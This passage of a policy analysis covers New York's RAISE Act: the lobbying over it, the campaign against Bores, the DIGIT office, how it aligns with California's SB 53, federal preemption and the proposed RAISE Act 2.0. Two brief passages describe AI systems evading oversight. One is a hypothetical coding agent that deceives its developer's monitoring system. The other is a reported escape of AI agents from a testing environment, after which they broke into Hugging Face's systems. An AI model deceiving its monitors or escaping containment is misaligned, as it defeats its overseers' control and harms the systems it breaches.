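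Such a lab would be subject to the full requirements if a company with revenue above $500 million controlled it, because the test counts affiliates' revenue. Otherwise, the requirements would take effect in the calendar year after the lab's own revenue passed $500 million. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's model is.

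The new test also covers some companies that the June bill did not. The June bill covered only training runs costing more than $100 million, so it would have exempted a company with $2 billion in revenue that spent $60 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations. That company now has the full duties, and more companies like it should be covered as computing prices fall.

### What the trade groups got

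The groups got rid of the ban on "unreasonable risk", which was the provision that most threatened a product launch and the clearest example of the "ill-defined standards" Hedger had complained of. BSA had called the reporting scheme vague, and the new list of incidents is much narrower. The revenue test addressed the network's complaint about startups more fully than the June bill did. The groups did not get a veto, and they did not persuade New York to leave the matter to Congress or regulate only misuse.

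The groups lost ground on publication requirements. Large frontier developers must still publish detailed safety frameworks, although BSA had warned that published protocols would help attackers. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, which the June bill did not require. NetChoice's argument about compelled speech is therefore stronger against the final law than against the bill NetChoice wanted Hochul to veto. Developers can redact the frameworks and summaries to protect trade secrets and public safety, and the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The May signatories had objected to special treatment for Empire AI, which the final law exempts by name.

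In Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), Samuels thanked Hochul and called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy." Vanessa Day, executive director of the American Innovators Network, was less enthusiastic. In *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, she welcomed amendments that "recognize the unique needs of Little Tech" but said the law still added to a patchwork. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support.

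The sponsors also claimed victory. Gounardes called the act "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The Tech Oversight Project celebrated it as "a rebuke to Big Tech's influence in the Trump White House". Eight days earlier, the group had helped parents ask for the bill as the legislature had passed it.

### Did the lobbying cause the changes?

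The most direct evidence is in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), which reported that technology lobbyists negotiated changes to bring the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that companies needed uniform state laws. Before the signing, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that AI companies and startups were making the same request. Their request and Hochul's proposal are so similar that coincidence is unlikely.

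The evidence that money influenced Hochul is weaker. David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who had signed the May investors' letter, had recently held fundraisers for her. But Bores had held one too, which raised $250,000 for her campaign, according to Lapowsky. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed her decision to collect donations from both sides. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Transformer that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

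One of Lapowsky's sources suggested that Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), had "scared" the governor. The group released its first advertisement against Bores in the same week as the redline. The source called this suggestion a "gut reaction", and there is no stronger public evidence for it.

The existence of SB 53 could explain much of the rewrite, even without donations or threats. The largest developers already had to comply with SB 53, so copying it imposed few new costs on them and gave Hochul a text that another large state had adopted. President Trump was also preparing an executive order against state AI laws, which he signed two days after the redline, and matching laws in two states may have seemed easier to defend than a stricter law in one. Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had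 sought, since the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. If they were right, Hochul wasn't simply doing what the local industry asked. Lobbyists probably helped persuade her to use SB 53 as the base, but the claim that advertising or fundraising changed her mind is unproven.

### The campaign against Bores

Leading the Future got its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and other technology investors. It named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Its first advertisement, released through an affiliate called Think Big, repeated the trade groups' case, claiming that the RAISE Act would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe".

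Fortune (2026) reported that the group spent $8 million against Bores, while super PACs that favour AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting him. Anthropic backed one of those super PACs, Public First Action. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) put spending by AI and technology groups on both sides slightly higher, at more than $29 million.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher, as CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) reported. Lasher took 39% of the vote without heavy spending from any AI company on his behalf. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies behind the spending in the race that he would not take his cues from either.

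The figures do not show that the super PAC beat Bores. The groups supporting him outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, several other candidates were running, and the attacks made a little-known state legislator famous. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also warned against treating the result as "a simple tale of AI super PAC money yielding results". Newsday reported before the vote that Bores feared the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. It could do that even if the advertisements changed few votes.

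### Preparing for January 2027

The final law puts a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already oversees cybersecurity rules for New York's financial institutions, in charge of implementing it. The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and its head reports to the department's superintendent. The parents had correctly assured Hochul that the June bill would create no "new bureaucracy".

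On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who became deputy director after heading compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Bores and Gounardes joined Hochul at the announcement.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. In an announcement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the governor told large frontier developers "to register with New York State by January 1, 2027". They must name their major owners and three contacts, renew the filing at least every two years, and pay a share of DIGIT's costs. Companies that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Neither the law nor the announcement names the companies covered, but DIGIT must publish a list of those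 that register.

A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In September James's office had also publicised a portal where technology workers could report dangerous AI development. However, the RAISE Act itself still does not protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

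DIGIT can write regulations, including new reporting requirements, so the companies' duties may grow without another vote. It must also publish a yearly report from 2028 with any recommended changes to the law. Hochul has said the state could look into an AI "kill switch", an idea Bores left out of his early draft. Legislators may act sooner on audits, since a proposed successor to the act would require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

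## Did New York's law fragment the rules?

When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, no state had a law on frontier models, so the trade groups' warning about a patchwork was a prediction. California enacted SB 53 that September, and Illinois has since followed. New York's final law copies most of California's. A company covered by both must submit a second set of filings and meet a shorter deadline, but it can comply with both. A bill introduced in October 2026 would make the two states' laws diverge again.

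### The objection

Hedger warned Hochul of a "fractured and potentially contradictory web of state laws" that would put New York companies at a disadvantage. In the 12 May letter, which the R Street Institute published, the Software & Information Industry Association and the other signatories also warned of conflicts with other state or federal rules.

Two laws strictly conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other, and neither Hedger nor the signatories named duties that conflicted in this way. The likelier problem was overlap, with each state using its own definitions, forms and tests of who is covered. Overlap also costs companies money, and by autumn 2025 it was a realistic worry. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) noted that SB 53 used revenue to decide which companies it covered, while the June bill used computing costs, so the two could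 cover different companies.

Hedger's point about New York companies is weaker. A California developer that offered its model in New York would have had the same duties as one based in Manhattan. The Manhattan company would have been at a disadvantage only against rivals that did not offer their models in the state.

The May signatories also said New York would become a "de facto national regulator", with power over developers that had no direct business ties to the state. The March text had no territorial limit, but four days after the letter, version A added one. Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1424* (2026) reproduces the clause, which confines the act to models that someone develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in the state. The act therefore doesn't cover a model with no developers, users or servers in New York.

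The words "in part" still give the law a broad reach. A chatbot offered nationwide is deployed partly in New York, and its developer is unlikely to write a separate safety plan for New Yorkers. The signatories were therefore right that New York's standard would affect models used across the country. The sponsors later presented this as an advantage. After California's governor signed SB 53, they said in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025) that the two states could create "a new, de facto national standard".

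### The case for states acting first

Bores accepted much of the objection. When Tech Brew asked whether a patchwork was a real problem, he said it was, adding that "if 50 states have 50 different rules forever, that is not good". He thought states should try out policies, drop the bad ones and give Congress something to build on. By his count, Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 and New York passed 774. He said it would be a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

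The speed Bores praised burdens companies, which must keep up with each revision. Lawmakers rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, and Gounardes has already proposed another version.

Gounardes complained to Transformer that Congress could not "legislate its way out of a paper bag". Bores thought a federal law would be best, but said "the optimal version is one that exists".

In May 2025 congressional Republicans proposed to stop states from regulating AI models for ten years. The RAISE Act's sponsors responded in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (Gounardes, 2025) on 12 May, the same day as the trade groups' joint letter. The sponsors warned of a "10-year regulatory vacuum" and argued that nobody could declare such a fast-changing technology safe and then leave it unmonitored for a decade. This is a good answer to a ban that replaces state law with nothing, but a weaker one to Hedger, who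 asked for federal regulation.

The sponsors also cited SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice as proof that such duties were workable, although Hedger had cited the EU's approach as the one to avoid. The patchwork complaint was about the cost of adapting a safety plan for each new regulator, and companies' acceptance of the code is weak evidence about that cost.

### The final law beside California's

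The two laws now use the same computing and revenue tests to decide which companies have the full duties. Gluck found in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that they also define catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident identically. The publication duties match too, including the rule that a company must review its safety framework every year and republish it within 30 days of a material change.

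The remaining differences are mostly about how each state runs its system.

| Matter | California's SB 53 | New York's final law |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from confirming the incident or having a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, within the Department of Financial Services |
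| Registration and fees | None | Large frontier developers register at least every two years and pay a share of DIGIT's costs |
| Power to change the rules | A state agency can recommend new definitions to the legislature | DIGIT can write regulations |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblower protections | Ban on retaliation; large frontier developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel | None in the act |
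| Territorial limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| University research | No exemption | Exempt |

The sponsors changed the wording from how companies "approach" risks to how they "handle" them, which Gluck thought might have no practical effect. The law firm Cooley concluded in its guide, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, that companies could feasibly use one compliance programme for both states if they allowed for the differences.

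New York's law has no whistleblower protections, which makes it weaker than California's but adds no work for companies. Its registration requirement does add work, but not much for a company with $500 million in revenue.

DIGIT's power to write regulations could matter more over time. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lists some of the extra requirements DIGIT may consider, including providing more information after an incident and sending safety frameworks directly to the office. If DIGIT used that power often, the two states' laws could diverge without a vote in either state.

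### One incident, two reports

Suppose a large frontier developer sells a coding agent in both states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027, its engineers find logs suggesting that, during real use, the agent has been deceiving the company's monitoring system in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They confirm this on Friday.

If Monday's logs are enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, the report to New York is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, a day before the engineers are sure. California allows 15 days from discovery, so its deadline is 19 January if Monday counts as the day of discovery, or 23 January if Friday does.

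Both states ask for the same information: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company could write one report and send it to both offices on Thursday. It could instead wait and send California a more complete report, but it would then have to explain any differences from its New York report.

If the agent posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority in both states. Under the New York State Senate's text, that authority could be a law enforcement or public safety agency.

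A company that reported to neither state could face a penalty of up to $1 million in each. If it had violated New York's law before, the combined maximum would be $4 million.

### Harmony or patchwork?

Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) argue in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that the final law harmonises with existing rules instead of adding to a patchwork. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, they said developers of frontier models did not yet face the substantial extra burden that supporters of federal preemption had predicted. But the American Innovators Network said at the signing that the law still added to the patchwork.

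The network is literally right that the law fragmented the rules, since the company in the example must deal with two offices, two deadlines and two possible fines. Carnegie's account describes the cost of compliance better, because most of the work is the same for both states. Neither law is likely to cover many of the network's own members.

When Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in February 2026, only two states had such laws. By October there were three: California, New York and Illinois. In *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), a study of the three laws, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Even so, each state that copies the model may add another office and another form.

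States could reduce the duplication by cooperating. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that they share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help officials see the same evidence, but companies would save work only if the states also agreed to accept a single filing.

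In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, submitted testimony on a package of AI bills before the New York City Council. The Chamber raised the patchwork objection again and asked the council to consider whether its bills were necessary now that the state had the RAISE Act (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*).

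### Where federal preemption stands

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. President Trump sought it in his executive order of December 2025, but the order did not itself cancel the RAISE Act or SB 53. In the order, Trump directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override state rules. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that the FCC has never regulated AI developers in this way and probably lacks the authority to displace state AI laws. They note that a leaked draft named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not mention it.

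Congress is the more likely route to federal preemption. Two attempts to bar state AI regulation failed there in 2025, and by March 2026 the White House was urging lawmakers to try again. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covered laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), which would probably have included the RAISE Act.

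The draft was only a partial win for industry. It would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In Albany, the trade groups had fought yearly audits. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, despite Trahan's involvement.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), dated 22 July, uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and their term "large frontier developer". It also provides for licensed "independent verification organizations". If Congress sets a national standard in these terms, companies could reuse much of what they have prepared for California and New York.

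As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden the state laws, but the argument continues. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, had contested every federal move towards preemption since the previous December.

New York's law also lets DIGIT designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to or stricter than the state's. Companies could then follow the federal rule and send New York copies of their reports. California's law has a similar provision, so a single federal rule could remove most of the duplication in the coding-agent example without preempting either state law.

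Nobody appears to have challenged the RAISE Act in court. NetChoice sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a different law, which requires websites to display warnings written by the state. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) presents that case as one about compelled speech, an objection NetChoice also raised against the June bill. The group could bring a similar claim against the RAISE Act's publication requirements. The best-known court fight over a state AI law concerns Colorado's, according to Addicting Info's October 2026 explainer, *Who gets to regulate AI?*

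### RAISE Act 2.0

At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. They said recent incidents showed the need for stronger oversight. In July, according to StateScoop, a swarm of AI agents escaped from an internal testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The bill would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion developing their models over three years. This threshold is meant to cover well-funded companies with no public product, which the final law's revenue test can miss. A lab with no revenue that spent $400 million a year would be covered in its third year. A lab that spent $150 million on a single training run, and little else, would have faced full duties under the June bill but would fall well short of the new threshold.

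Covered companies would have to:

- let independent examiners, licensed by the state, evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments;
- report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, including whether they use models to speed up the development of new ones; and
- report significant increases in a model's risk, or in its ability to automate research, within 72 hours.

DIGIT could limit the computing power a company used for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York.

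Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the examiners were among the bill's most important provisions. Regulators now depend largely on what companies choose to disclose and on employees who speak out. Snyder said that after the Hugging Face incident, outside researchers got limited access to company information and only a few days to review it. An examiner with a legal right to inspect would be a clear improvement, if the state could find enough qualified people. In 2025, investors doubted that enough AI auditors existed.

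These provisions would undo much of New York's alignment with California. SB 53 does not require audits and uses revenue to decide which companies have the full duties. Companies would need a separate compliance programme for New York. The differences from federal proposals might be smaller, since the June draft in Congress included audits and the July text included licensed verifiers.

The power over computing would be a bigger change. A company generally trains a model once for all its markets, so if DIGIT could limit training in another state because the model would be used in New York, its decision would affect customers everywhere. The May signatories' phrase "de facto national regulator" would then fit much better than it did in 2025. The company could instead keep the model out of New York, but that would be costly for most developers.

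None of the trade groups that fought the RAISE Act appears to have responded publicly to the new bill by early December. They would presumably object to the examiners, since they opposed compulsory audits in 2025. In testimony on the city's bills, Tomkowitz said businesses cannot judge the cost of complying with standards that officials have yet to write. The groups could also make that argument against a power to cap computing whenever DIGIT finds it necessary.
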